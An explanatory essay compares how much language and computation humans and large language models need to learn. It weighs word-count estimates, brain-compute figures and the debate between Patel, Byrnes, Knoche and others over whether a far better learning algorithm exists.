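# Human sample efficiency as evidence that better learning algorithms exist

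## How much data and computation humans and models need

A large language model is a computer program that learns by predicting text. During training, it is given an enormous body of writing and repeatedly predicts the next piece. The training procedure compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that later predictions improve slightly. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, gives the model its grammar, its store of facts and much of its ability to reason. Children acquire grammar, a smaller store of facts and the ability to reason from far less language, by listening, talking, playing and later reading.

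Researchers agree that humans learn from far less data than models do, but disagree about what this proves. Some see the human brain as a working example of a learning algorithm (a procedure that turns experience into knowledge or skill) far better than any that engineers now use, and think that people, or AI systems doing AI research, can find one as good. Others reply that the word counts for humans and models aren't comparable, because a newborn starts with structure and preferences shaped by evolution, a full set of senses, and a brain much larger than any model. Both sides need these counts, which are less settled than the commonly quoted ratios suggest.

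*Sample efficiency*, or data efficiency, is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. *Compute efficiency* is how little computation it needs. People often confuse the two, but a change that improves one can worsen the other. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer*, an interview with two senior Google researchers, Dean suggested that developers could get much more capable models from the text they already have by training on it perhaps a hundred times. They would use dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it cannot simply memorise the text. He added that this would be expensive. A model that learned more this way would be more sample-efficient, but its training would take about a hundred times as much computation as a single pass.

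*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to train language models on roughly as much text as a child encounters. It notes that earlier work on efficient training mostly aimed to save computation, time or money, and that few people tried to do the best they could with a fixed amount of data. Developers had plenty of text but were short of chips. Some of the human advantage in data may therefore exist because engineers did not try very hard to reduce the amount models need.

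### What a person hears and reads

The BabyLM organisers took their estimate of a child's exposure to language, between 2 million and 7 million words a year, from a 2017 study by Gilkerson and colleagues. Over twelve years, that comes to between 24 million and 84 million words, which Warstadt and colleagues round up to 100 million. This is the source of the often-repeated statement that children learn a language from fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 13. The figure covers all speech around the child, including speech the child only overhears. The amount of speech addressed to the child is smaller and can differ by a factor of ten or more between cultures and social classes.

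Gilkerson's team counted the words with LENA, a small recorder that a child wears for most of a day, and software that estimates how many adult words were spoken within earshot. *The home language environment and early language ability in rural Southwestern China* notes that the count leaves out words from televisions and other devices. *Home-literacy environments and language development in toddlers with Down syndrome* notes that the recordings behind LENA's norms come from children between 2 and 48 months old. The figures for later ages are therefore extrapolations. They assume that a ten-year-old at school hears about as many words a year as a toddler at home, and they don't include reading. Rounding up to 100 million makes up for some of these gaps, but nobody has measured how much.

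*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives a wider range. Frank, a psychologist at Stanford, takes about a million words a month as a soft upper limit on what a child hears, which comes to 60 million words by the age of five and a little over 200 million by twenty. A keen reader who finishes two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year, so a literate twenty-year-old might reach 400 million. A child in a home with little talk may hear only about 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by the age of five and some 30 million by twenty for someone who never learns to read. Such children still learn to talk, and they can still learn the rules of an unfamiliar board game at school. Six million words by the age of five is therefore a better estimate of how little language a human needs than 100 million by thirteen, though even children who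 hear that little may hear more than they need.

Estimates for adults tend to be rougher. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, its host Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, and arrives at about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads, on average about three quarters of an English word. Patel treats words as tokens, and converting them would raise his total by about a third, a negligible difference in this subject. His total implies about fifteen waking hours a day at that pace for eighteen years, or 11 million words a year, well above the Gilkerson range. One answer to *How does the human brain compare to deep learning on sample efficiency*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, assumes 50,000 words a day for 6,000 days and reaches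 300 million by the age of sixteen. In the Google interview, Shazeer put the figure at a billion tokens, and Dean did not object. That figure fits a long lifetime rather than a childhood, since eighty years at Patel's rate come to nearly 900 million words.

### What a model reads

How much text a language model learns from depends mostly on the year it was trained. BERT, a Google model from 2018, learned from a little over 3 billion words, which is already more than anyone hears in a lifetime. Frank lists about 500 billion tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, about a trillion for DeepMind's Chinchilla in 2022, and 3.6 trillion for an industry model whose figure leaked. Developers of open models have since reported training sets of roughly 15 to 40 trillion tokens. The leading companies keep their figures secret, so outsiders can make only rough estimates. Patel's essay puts frontier models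 somewhere between tens and hundreds of trillions of tokens.

If a current model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, a person who took in 11 million words a year would need about a million years to take in as many. A child's 100 million words would be about nine millionths of the model's corpus.

Those figures record what developers chose to use, and a model may need a good deal less. The Chinchilla paper works out the balance of model size and training data that gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of training computation. Developers now routinely train on far more data than that balance calls for, because a smaller model trained on more text can match a larger one trained on less, and it costs less to run each time somebody uses it. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, an April 2026 blackboard lecture by the head of a chip start-up, suggests that models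 may be a hundred times past the Chinchilla balance, and attributes this to reinforcement learning (training by reward for actions tried). A company that cared only about saving data would use fewer tokens, so the published totals overstate the need by some factor, which reflects the economics of serving millions of users.

A comparison between a child and a model should treat repetition the same way for both, since a corpus total may or may not count repeated passages. The BabyLM rules allowed developers to train a model on the same 100 million words as many times as they liked and counted those words only once, partly because brains seem to replay some of what they have taken in.

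### Why published gaps run from a thousandfold to a millionfold

The low figure comes from a May 2026 discussion among four leaders of Google's Gemini models, one of whom called human learning "a thousand times better than current LLM learning". He said a model needs a thousand times as much data as a highly capable person to reach roughly similar capabilities, perhaps a little better in some areas and a little worse in others. He compared the billion words a person hears in a lifetime with the trillions a model is trained on. The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* attributes these remarks to Shazeer, but they may be Dean's, because the transcript's speaker labels are unreliable. It attributes the same joke about twins first to Oriol Vinyals and a few minutes later to Shazeer.

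A thousandfold estimate understates the gap for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is about eleven thousand times a human lifetime of a billion words. A factor of one thousand fits a model trained on little more than a trillion tokens, as Chinchilla was in 2022. At the other extreme, Patel calls the gap "close to a million fold". His figure of 200 million tokens for a human gives a ratio of 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 for one trained on 100 trillion. A full million requires 200 trillion tokens, which is within the range he gives for models but at the end with the least evidence.

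The table divides each corpus by each human figure, counting four tokens to three words where the source counted words. The results are rounded.

| Human figure | GPT-3, 0.5 trillion tokens | 15 trillion | 40 trillion | 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million words: age 5, little talk at home (Frank) | 60,000 | 1.9 million | 5 million | 13 million |
| 100 million words: about age 13 (Warstadt and colleagues) | 3,800 | 110,000 | 300,000 | 750,000 |
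| 200 million tokens: adulthood (Dwarkesh Podcast) | 2,500 | 75,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| 400 million words: avid reader of 20 (Frank) | 900 | 28,000 | 75,000 | 190,000 |
| 1 billion tokens: a long life (Shazeer on the Dwarkesh Podcast) | 500 | 15,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |

Nearly all of the spread in the ratios comes from the choice of person and the choice of model. Moving down a column, from a five-year-old in a quiet home to an old person who has read and talked all her life, changes the ratio by a factor of more than a hundred. Moving along a row, from GPT-3 to the largest corpus plausibly attributed to a current model, changes it by a factor of two hundred. Counting tokens instead of words makes little difference. Older papers report smaller gaps because the models of 2023 were trained on less text. Frank found a gap of three to five orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and Warstadt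 and colleagues found one of three or four.

The most reasonable comparisons use an adolescent or adult and a model whose corpus size is known. In these, today's models train on 15,000 to 300,000 times as much language as the person has taken in. A ratio of a thousand is too low for any model of the past few years, and a ratio of a million requires comparing the model with a very young child or guessing that its corpus is very large. These ratios count only language and leave out the great deal that a person takes in through sight and the other senses.

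### What a brain computes

Estimating how much computation the brain does is much harder than counting words. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a pair of numbers, and large quantities are written in the form 1e15, a one followed by fifteen zeros. The usual starting point is Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and used four methods to estimate how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software.

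The estimate he trusts most is based on the signals between neurons. A brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the junctions across which one neuron influences another. Each synapse carries 0.1 to 1 signals per second on average, for a total of 1e13 to 1e15 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce what matters about each signal, the whole brain comes to 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second. The range is this wide because the number of signals and the computation needed for each are both uncertain by a factor of 100.

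A second method takes a part of the brain whose job machines can already roughly do, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales the machine's computation up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because it is unclear whether the machines really reproduce the function, what else the visual cortex may be doing, and whether the retina resembles the rest of the brain. Still, he takes the visual cortex as weak evidence that the first range is not much too low. The third method uses physics to set an upper limit. Landauer's principle gives a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so the brain's known energy use limits how many bits it can erase. The fourth method, which he only sketches, estimates the brain's computation from how much information it can move around.

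Putting these estimates together, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, and gives less than a one-in-ten chance that more than 1e21 is required. He hedges these figures heavily because he is not a neuroscientist, neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter, and he suspects that the experts willing to talk to him leaned towards low numbers. A better program might need far fewer operations, since the most efficient way to perform a task need not resemble the brain's. The machine would also need enough memory.

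This estimate of 1e15 FLOP per second is for running a brain, and for machines, running and training take very different amounts of computation. Carlsmith mentions an image classifier that took a billion times as much computation to train as it needs to classify one picture. A brain learns while it works, with no separate training run, so the computation that goes into lifetime learning is the running rate multiplied by time. Over a billion seconds, or a little under 32 years, that comes to 1e24 FLOP. Counting only the first eighteen years would give about 6e23, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in the rate. Forecasts of AI progress have since used the 1e24 figure, often without mentioning that its uncertainty spans four orders of magnitude.

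Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of training runs, estimates that training used about 2e25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 5e26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. Neither company has published its own figure.

| Brain's rate (FLOP per second) | Lifetime learning (FLOP) | GPT-4 used | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 1e22 | 2,000 times as much | 50,000 times as much |
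| 1e15 | 1e24 | 20 times as much | 500 times as much |
| 1e17 | 1e26 | a fifth as much | 5 times as much |

On the central estimate of the brain's speed, the largest training runs use tens to hundreds of times as much computation as a person does to learn, while the gap in data is a factor of tens or hundreds of thousands. The computation gap depends heavily on that estimate. If the brain works at 1e13 FLOP per second, Grok 4's excess in computation is about as large as the usual excess in data. If it works at 1e17, GPT-4 learned with less computation than a person does. In the improbable case of 1e21, one human life would take two thousand times as much computation as Grok 4's training.

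The gaps in data and computation differ because a brain does far more computation per word than a model does. At Patel's 2,000 words an hour, a new word arrives every 1.8 seconds, during which a brain at the central rate performs about 2e15 FLOP. Training a language model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, used about 1e12 FLOP per token, less than a thousandth of the brain's figure. This comparison overstates how much computation the brain devotes to language, because most of its activity in those 1.8 seconds goes to seeing, moving and keeping the body upright. Training GPT-3 on 500 billion tokens took about 5e23 FLOP, half the central estimate for a human lifetime, even though the model processed at least five hundred times as much language as any person.

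### Performance at what

By that reckoning, GPT-3 was a more compute-efficient learner than a person, but it could not do what a person can do. Sample efficiency and compute efficiency are both defined relative to a level of performance. The data gap is therefore D_model(p) / D_person(p), where D is the amount of data a learner needs to reach level p. The published ratios divide everything a model has read by everything a person has heard, which assumes that both have reached the same p, and on most tests they have not.

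A current model can answer questions on medieval law, organic chemistry and the bus routes of provincial towns, a far wider range of facts than any person knows. A learner cannot work out an arbitrary fact, so it has to come from data, however good the learning algorithm. A person who takes in 11 million words a year would need more than 250 years to hear the 3 billion words that BERT learned from. For breadth of factual knowledge, D_person(p) is therefore more data than anyone could take in over a lifetime, and the ratio has no useful value. Some of those 15 or 40 trillion tokens taught the model things that no human learner ever acquires, and it is unfair to count that part as inefficiency.

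Language models are trained to predict the next token, and people seem to be worse at this than even small models. *How does the human brain compare to deep learning on sample efficiency* notes that GPT-1, a small model from 2018, apparently outperformed humans at it, and no amount of reading has been shown to bring people up to its level. The post adds that nobody raises children to predict tokens, and that people who trained at it as others train at chess might do much better. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, argues that language models are superb at the wrong problem and learn the right one, talking sensibly, as a side effect, so we should expect them to need a lot of data. This is plausible, and it would make the choice of objective, rather than the quantity of data, the source of the problem. But the objective is part of the learning algorithm, so a learner that needs less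 text because it has a better objective is still more sample-efficient, and the gap between humans and models still needs explaining.

From the perspective of child psychology, Frank points out that researchers give children simple tasks with plenty of help, but give models hard reasoning problems with none. Some of the apparent gap may come from that difference in treatment, so he asks for tests that both can take on equal terms. Such tests are hard to design for a program that reads text, because most experiments with small children use things to look at and handle. The measure also has to suit the skill, since the ratio between the data that machines and people need is quite different for driving or playing a game than for language.

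The figures in the table can also understate the gap. If a model has read 40 trillion tokens and still fails at something an ordinary adult can do, it needs an unknown amount more than 40 trillion to learn that ability, and the true gap is larger than any of those figures. The single ratios that people quote average over both these abilities and encyclopaedic ones, in which people cannot match models.

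Frank nevertheless expects a gap to remain when humans and models are tested equally, because adults pass most of the tests that researchers set for language models, and even the most literate adults have encountered only a few hundred million words. Humans and models perform similarly enough on those tests to be compared, and the humans have needed thousands of times less text.

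## The argument that much better learning algorithms must exist

People learn to talk and reason from a tiny fraction of the text that language models are trained on. Many people conclude from this that engineers could build much better learning algorithms. Their argument is roughly as follows.

1. People reach a given level of competence from far less data than current models need.
2. The brain is a physical system that does a bounded amount of computation.
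3. What people inherit cannot account for that competence, so they must acquire most of it by learning during their lives.
4. Therefore an efficient algorithm for lifetime learning exists, and human brains run it.
5. Therefore AI researchers, human or artificial, could find that algorithm or a better one.

The first two premises are empirical, and few people dispute them in this loose form. Critics focus on the third. If all three are true, then an efficient algorithm exists, assuming that a computer can do what a brain does with similar resources. People rarely state this assumption, but most AI researchers accept it. The final step, that researchers could find the algorithm, does not follow. An algorithm can be short and certain to exist but still be hard to find, like the combination to a locked safe.

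*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes a modest version of the argument, that better data efficiency must be possible because people can learn a new written character from a single example. The paper also predicts that data efficiency will rise, but it bases that prediction on the work researchers were already doing to improve it.

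The premise about bounded computation matters because mathematicians already know of a learner that needs very little data but unlimited computation. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, combines the predictions of every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, giving a program n bits long a weight of 2^−n. Its total error, even over an endless sequence, stays below a limit proportional to the length of the shortest program that describes the sequence, so it learns simple patterns from a handful of examples. No computer can run it, so the brain, which learns from little data on about twenty watts, is a more useful example.

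### Has learning itself improved?

In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel defends the argument up to the claim that a much better learning algorithm exists. He concludes that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether". A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. By Patel's calculation, even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by only a factor of about ten. A model would therefore need a different way of learning to learn from as little data as people do.

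Patel also doubts that learning has become much more efficient recently. He thinks models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and he sees reinforcement learning as a way to produce that data. Developers have a model attempt a task many times, select the successful attempts with a checking program, and train the model to predict them much as it would ordinary text. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds, so companies also pay experts to write worked examples. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, including specialists in polishing Word documents. One common training method has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

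Patel's other evidence is a finding by Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. A rival can copy data by querying a public model and training on its answers, but can't copy training tricks that way. Patel reasons that catching up would be harder if the tricks were behind most of the progress. This is weak evidence, because open developers publish many of their methods, researchers change employers, and answers copied from a better model pass on some of the benefit of whatever tricks improved it. Albert Gu, who designs model architectures, gives more direct testimony in *More learning, less data*. He calls it an open secret that most of the work on large general-purpose models goes into the data, and suspects that this is because the models learn inefficiently. But the amount of work that goes into data doesn't show how much of the progress came from it.

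If Patel is right, developers have barely begun to improve how models learn, so there is still a lot of room for improvement. It would also mean that several years of enormous spending brought them little closer to an algorithm that learns the way people do, which is a reason to doubt they will find one soon.

### From less data to less computation

In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain might inform artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of things people can. He starts with the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. He believes that the cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, starting from random settings, and that most of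 human intelligence comes from it. The same brain design, unmodified, produced farming, science and rockets, which have little to do with life on the savannah. He adds that the genome is too small to hold a very complicated design. Nobody knows how the cortex works. Dozens of theories contradict one another, and the simulations built on them are only toy models.

In an exchange with Samuel Knoche, Byrnes made a version of the argument that doesn't rely on word counts. Knoche had pointed out that a teenager learning to drive brings nearly two decades of experience to the first lesson. Byrnes replied that a machine could have that experience too. He thinks that any known general-purpose learning algorithm, given the equivalent of eighteen years of videos, books and virtual worlds and then thirty hours of driving, would still not drive as well as a person. If it could, he argued, somebody would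 have done it, since it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing. This is a better argument than any ratio of words to tokens because it gives both learners the same data. But nobody has run the experiment with a model as large as a brain, and Knoche thinks it somewhat more likely than not that a greatly enlarged version of an existing algorithm could learn to drive from about two years of varied driving.

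Byrnes's best-known claim is his guess that AGI will need about one consumer gaming GPU, both to run and to train from scratch. He estimates that the training will take about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4. He bases the estimate mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain does. Sample efficiency has some bearing on his view, but he has corrected the common misreading that he inferred the estimate from it.

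Byrnes worked through that estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He starts from Carlsmith's count of signals between neurons and cuts the top of the range by a factor of ten, to between 1e13 and 1e14 signals per second, because he thinks the higher estimates of synapse counts and firing rates are mistaken. He allows one FLOP per signal, where Carlsmith allowed up to 100. He then argues that programmers who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly for a chip, without imitating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate the transistors of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Byrnes thinks this might save another factor of 100, but he doesn't justify the number. He settles on 1e14 FLOP per second as a very conservative upper bound.

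Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card on sale when Byrnes was writing, performs 8.3e13 operations per second. He gave a 75 per cent probability that one home computer with this card could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, about three years after the method became widely known.

The estimate of training compute from running compute is also based on the brain. Raising a newborn to be a twenty-year-old engineer takes about twenty times as much computation as the engineer's brain does in a year of work. Byrnes cites an estimate that the corresponding ratio for AI models may be several hundred million, and has no good explanation for the difference. If the human ratio applied, training would take 1e14 FLOP per second for twenty years, or about 6e22 FLOP, roughly 1/300 of what GPT-4 used. One RTX 4090 would need 24 years to do that much. Byrnes says that training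 on a single card might take many months, so he must think the true requirement is well below his upper bound. He expects developers to use about ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks.

Memory is a weaker part of the case. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information. He raised this to 100 after a reader reminded him of people such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised thousands of books. The new figure exceeds the graphics card's own 24 gigabytes of memory, but Byrnes stood by his overall probabilities.

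The number of cards needed to run the AI depends on the brain's speed, not on the gap in data. It would take about a dozen at Carlsmith's central figure of 1e15 FLOP per second, or more than a thousand at 1e17. Someone could therefore accept everything about human sample efficiency and still expect AGI to need a data centre. Knoche expects that whatever is missing from current methods will take more computation. On the central estimate of the brain's speed, an algorithm copied from the brain would save far less computation than it would text.

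### From existing to being findable

If a far better algorithm exists and would be very valuable, it is odd that nobody has found it. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much money at stake. He lists a few simple ideas that arrived surprisingly late, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. The Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, has a million-dollar prize and may have an elegant proof. These examples show that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time despite large rewards, but not how long this one will.

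Researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer, the design behind most language models, and the best of them match it without doing much better. One commenter on Byrnes's essay takes this as evidence against him and concludes that progress comes mostly from scale. Another replies that all these designs may share the limits of the general approach. These results fit both explanations, because nobody has yet tested a design that works as Byrnes thinks the cortex does.

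The search might also be extremely expensive. Nathan, a reader of Dwarkesh Patel's essay, replied that the brain is an existence proof, but that matching it might take $100 trillion of research on chips and methods. Patel gave no estimate of his own. He answered that companies are right to keep improving what already works, and that studying the gap between AI and human learning shows what they must solve before reaching AGI. He added that AI with human-like learning, on top of the speed and coordination of digital minds, would be much more alarming.

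Another commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that the search for better learning algorithms is becoming easier. A training run of 3e23 FLOP, roughly a human lifetime's worth, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later, which would let many more groups afford to test learning algorithms at that scale. On these grounds alone, the commenter would put the chance of AGI within ten years no higher than about 25 per cent. That seems about right, since lower costs don't help researchers choose which experiments to run.

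Patel describes the AI companies' plan as automating AI research first and then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. One of his readers called this circular, since systems that don't learn as people do would have to discover how people learn. But researchers can engineer an ability they lack, as people did when they built aeroplanes. A more serious difficulty is that the automated researchers may be poorly suited to the task. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that when AI first matches humans at AI research, it will compensate for weaker generalisation and sample efficiency with faster thinking and more parallel copies. Those weaknesses could matter a great deal in inventing a new kind of learning algorithm, where there are few worked examples to imitate. Byrnes doubts that language models will find the algorithm and expects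 them to be useful in the way earlier research software was.

### Opposite forecasts from the same premise

In *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard agrees with Byrnes that language models will not become AGI and that something fundamental is missing. Bouchard lists data efficiency as one of six unsolved problems, along with hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, generalisation and reliability. One example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which had to imitate 971,000 human games, about eighteen years of continuous play, before it could improve by playing against itself.

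Bouchard thinks AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years, but sees no way to tell whether it is 30 or 120 years away, because nobody understands the science involved or can predict when someone will. Bouchard also considers it impossible for AGI to invent itself, because humans must first build an AI that can invent things. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether an AI that needs a lot of data could learn to invent and then design a more efficient successor.

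The essay's claim that language models have made no progress on any of the six problems is too strong. A commenter pointed to OpenAI's o3 model, which reached human-level scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that each give only a few examples of a pattern. Bouchard was unimpressed by the details of the result, in which the model made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. But as the commenter replied, the model had to combine those attempts into a single answer, and an earlier model would have failed with any number of attempts.

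Byrnes forecast in 2025 that the new kind of AI would probably arrive in 5 to 25 years. This overlaps with what Bouchard allows, but they differ much more over what happens next. Once the new approach first looks relevant to AGI, Byrnes expects superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at almost everything, to follow within two years, and perhaps after only 0 to 30 person-years of research. He argues that language models became useful quickly by imitating human writing, while a brain-like system would have to work its way up to human understanding from nothing. He compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and needed little further work to go from skilled human play to far beyond it. He expects most of the difficulty to come before outsiders notice anything, after which a small group could move very fast.

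Such a jump is plausible if one compact algorithm is missing, and much less so if Bouchard's six problems need six separate solutions. Byrnes can point out that a single organ with one design handles all six, which makes a shared solution more likely. But the brain has many parts besides the cortex. A commenter who has modelled the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions, suspects that the cortex works in much the same way as a transformer and that the important differences are in the regions beneath it. On that view, AGI would probably be a language model with several additions, which developers could make one at a time.

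## The argument that the comparison misleads

In the 2026 LessWrong post *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, Samuel Knoche makes the fullest case against inferring from human learning that a much better algorithm exists. Knoche accepts the raw numbers but denies that they measure the quality of a learning algorithm. He thinks other differences between people and models account for most of the gap. He disputes the assumptions that people inherit little that matters and that whatever they do during their lives must be something engineers haven't thought of yet.

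### Taking the gap apart

A learner's prior is whatever it brings to a task before seeing the task's data. Knoche thinks the most startling ratios come from comparing a person who has a rich prior with a network that starts from random numbers. In driving, the ratio changes greatly when the person's earlier experience is counted. Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast puts a teenager's driving practice at about 20 hours. Tesla's customers have driven some 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software, which at 30 miles an hour comes to about 330 million hours, or 17 million times the teenager's practice. If the teenager's sixteen years of waking life also count as training, the human total rises to about 90,000 hours and the ratio falls below 4,000. The same calculation for Waymo, whose cars have driven themselves about 200 million miles on public roads, gives a ratio of about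 75.

These ratios are rough because the companies may not learn from every mile, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Even counting the sixteen years, Patel finds a gap of three or four orders of magnitude. Earlier experience therefore explains much of the gap in driving, but a large gap remains.

Evolution supplies another part of the prior. Knoche cites a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who hid the visual cues in a simple video game, such as which objects were ladders. Players took less than two minutes to finish the original game and more than twenty to finish the altered one. The experiment shows how much people rely on what they already know, but it can't separate what they inherited from what they learned. Evolution also gave people rewards, such as curiosity and social approval, that steer children towards useful experience. Knoche thinks engineers could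 rediscover some of these rewards fairly easily but would need a lot of computation to recreate others.

Word counts leave out the data that children get from their senses. Knoche estimates that a child's eyes deliver more information by age twelve than the largest published text corpora contain. A child who can already tell animals apart by sight may need to hear the word "zebra" only once to learn it.

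Brains are also larger than models, and larger networks need less data to reach the same error. Knoche thinks this matters most for cars, because the network that steers a car has to run on the car's own computer. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters, whereas a brain has thousands of times as many synapses. Both Tesla and Waymo already train their software in learned simulators, so he doubts that a missing training method holds them back. He infers this from the hardware, not from a test of a much larger driving network.

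Language models lack a method that the brain probably uses, which is to practise in imagination with a world model, a learned simulator of the environment. This lets an agent learn more from each real attempt. One program that does this outscored people on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play. Knoche admits that nobody has demonstrated a world model general enough for everything that language models do.

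Developers have also had little commercial reason to train on less text. Training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on four times as much fresh text, but fresh text has usually been better value for money.

Knoche gives little weight to another candidate, a better rule for adjusting connections. Models use backpropagation, which traces each error back through the network to work out how to change each parameter. The brain almost certainly does something else, but alternatives modelled on biology haven't beaten backpropagation in large models. Nobody knows the brain's rule, however, so these results may only mean that researchers have guessed wrong.

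### Known methods and the price of saving data

One of Knoche's two logically independent conclusions is that AI needs no wholly new kind of algorithm. He expects familiar components, such as world models, replay of past experience and synthetic data, to close most of what remains of the gap. On this view, the main work left is to combine and scale them, so Bouchard is wrong to treat sample efficiency as a sign that AGI is far off.

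Knoche and Byrnes both think that language models lack a way to learn and plan with a world model, so their disagreement on this point is narrower than it looks. Byrnes thinks nobody has discovered the version that matters, but Knoche expects it to resemble what researchers already have. One commenter on Knoche's post agreed that the ingredients seem to exist, but said that transformers were a solved problem in the same sense twenty years before anyone published the design. If combining the known parts takes a discovery as large as the transformer, Byrnes could reasonably call the result a new algorithm.

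Knoche also concludes that most ways to save data require more computation. An agent that practises inside its world model has to run the model many times for each real attempt. A developer who supplements a limited body of text by having a model write variations on it needs computation to generate them. Knoche acknowledges exceptions. In one experiment, researchers briefly trained a language model on patterns from simulated grids before showing it any text, and it then learned faster and predicted better. He expects such gains to run out as methods improve, until developers can save data only by using more computation. He infers that training AGI will probably take at least a thousand times the computation that the best consumer graphics card can supply, whereas Byrnes guesses that one card will be enough.

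There must be a point beyond which developers can't reduce both data and computation at once, but a list of known methods can't show how far away it is. The brain is a difficult case for Knoche because, on the central estimate of its speed, a person learns with about a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4 and from thousands of times less text. Unless the brain computes much faster than that estimate, or evolution did much of the learning in advance, people need less data and less computation than models do.

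### Other doubts about the comparison

In 2023, Frank offered three explanations of the gap and noted that more than one could be true. Infants may be born with some knowledge of objects, agents and events, or with brains structured to acquire it quickly. Children's senses connect words to the things they refer to. Children also learn much of their language in conversation, often from adults who simplify what they say, while a model in pretraining processes text from unrelated sources and can't ask questions about it.

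Knoche's list doesn't include conversation. Frank's evidence that it matters is that chatbots probably converse well because they were trained on human feedback. This suggests that interaction improves conversation, but not that it reduces the amount of language a learner needs. Knoche doubts that a carefully ordered curriculum matters much, because children pick up most things without one.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, also doubts that children learn quickly because they choose what to learn. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, he points out that small children may choose to watch the same video hundreds of times. He rejects sensory input as an explanation too, because most of it is repetitive, and on this point he sides with Patel against Knoche.

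Gwern thinks that artificial networks learn from small amounts of data roughly as well as brains do when both are tested on equal terms. His examples include models that learn from a few cases in a prompt, models trained on child-sized collections of text, and tests in which people can't use what they already know. He also compares the games AlphaZero played against itself with all the games human professionals have ever played. This comparison favors the machine, because no grandmaster has studied more than a tiny part of those human games, though every grandmaster benefits from the theory drawn from them. Gwern still regards the amount of data pretraining takes as an unsolved puzzle, and proposes training much larger networks in a different way.

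Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has suggested that models like GPT-4 may have a "much better learning algorithm" than the brain (Fortune, 2023). He said that the brain has 100 trillion connections and the technology behind ChatGPT has between 500 billion and a trillion, yet GPT-4 knows "hundreds of times more" than any single person.

On those figures, GPT-4 holds at least 20,000 times as much knowledge per connection as a person does. But knowledge per connection measures how compactly a learner stores what it knows, not how little data it needs. A model that read 10,000 times as much as a person and knew 300 times as much would have gained only 3 per cent as much knowledge per word as the person. The comparison also understates how compactly the brain stores knowledge, since many of its connections are used for sight and movement.

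At a panel held by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2023), Hinton said that researchers used to compare how much an MIT undergraduate and an untrained network could learn from a little data. He argued that the difference on a new task is much smaller when the undergraduate is compared with a large language model. In his view, people learn quickly because they have a very rich prior, and he sees no reason why machines can't have one too. He gave no measurements. There is also still a large gap in the data needed to acquire the prior, since the model needed trillions of words and the undergraduate didn't.

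Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, tried to account for that earlier stage in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with Patel. He conceded that there is "an actual sample efficiency difference". But a model starts from random numbers, while a newborn's brain already has regions wired to its inputs and outputs, so he suggested that pretraining lies somewhere between evolution and human learning. He placed in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its prompt without changing its parameters, between a person's long-term and short-term learning. If he is right, the ratio of a model's corpus to a child's compares two different processes.

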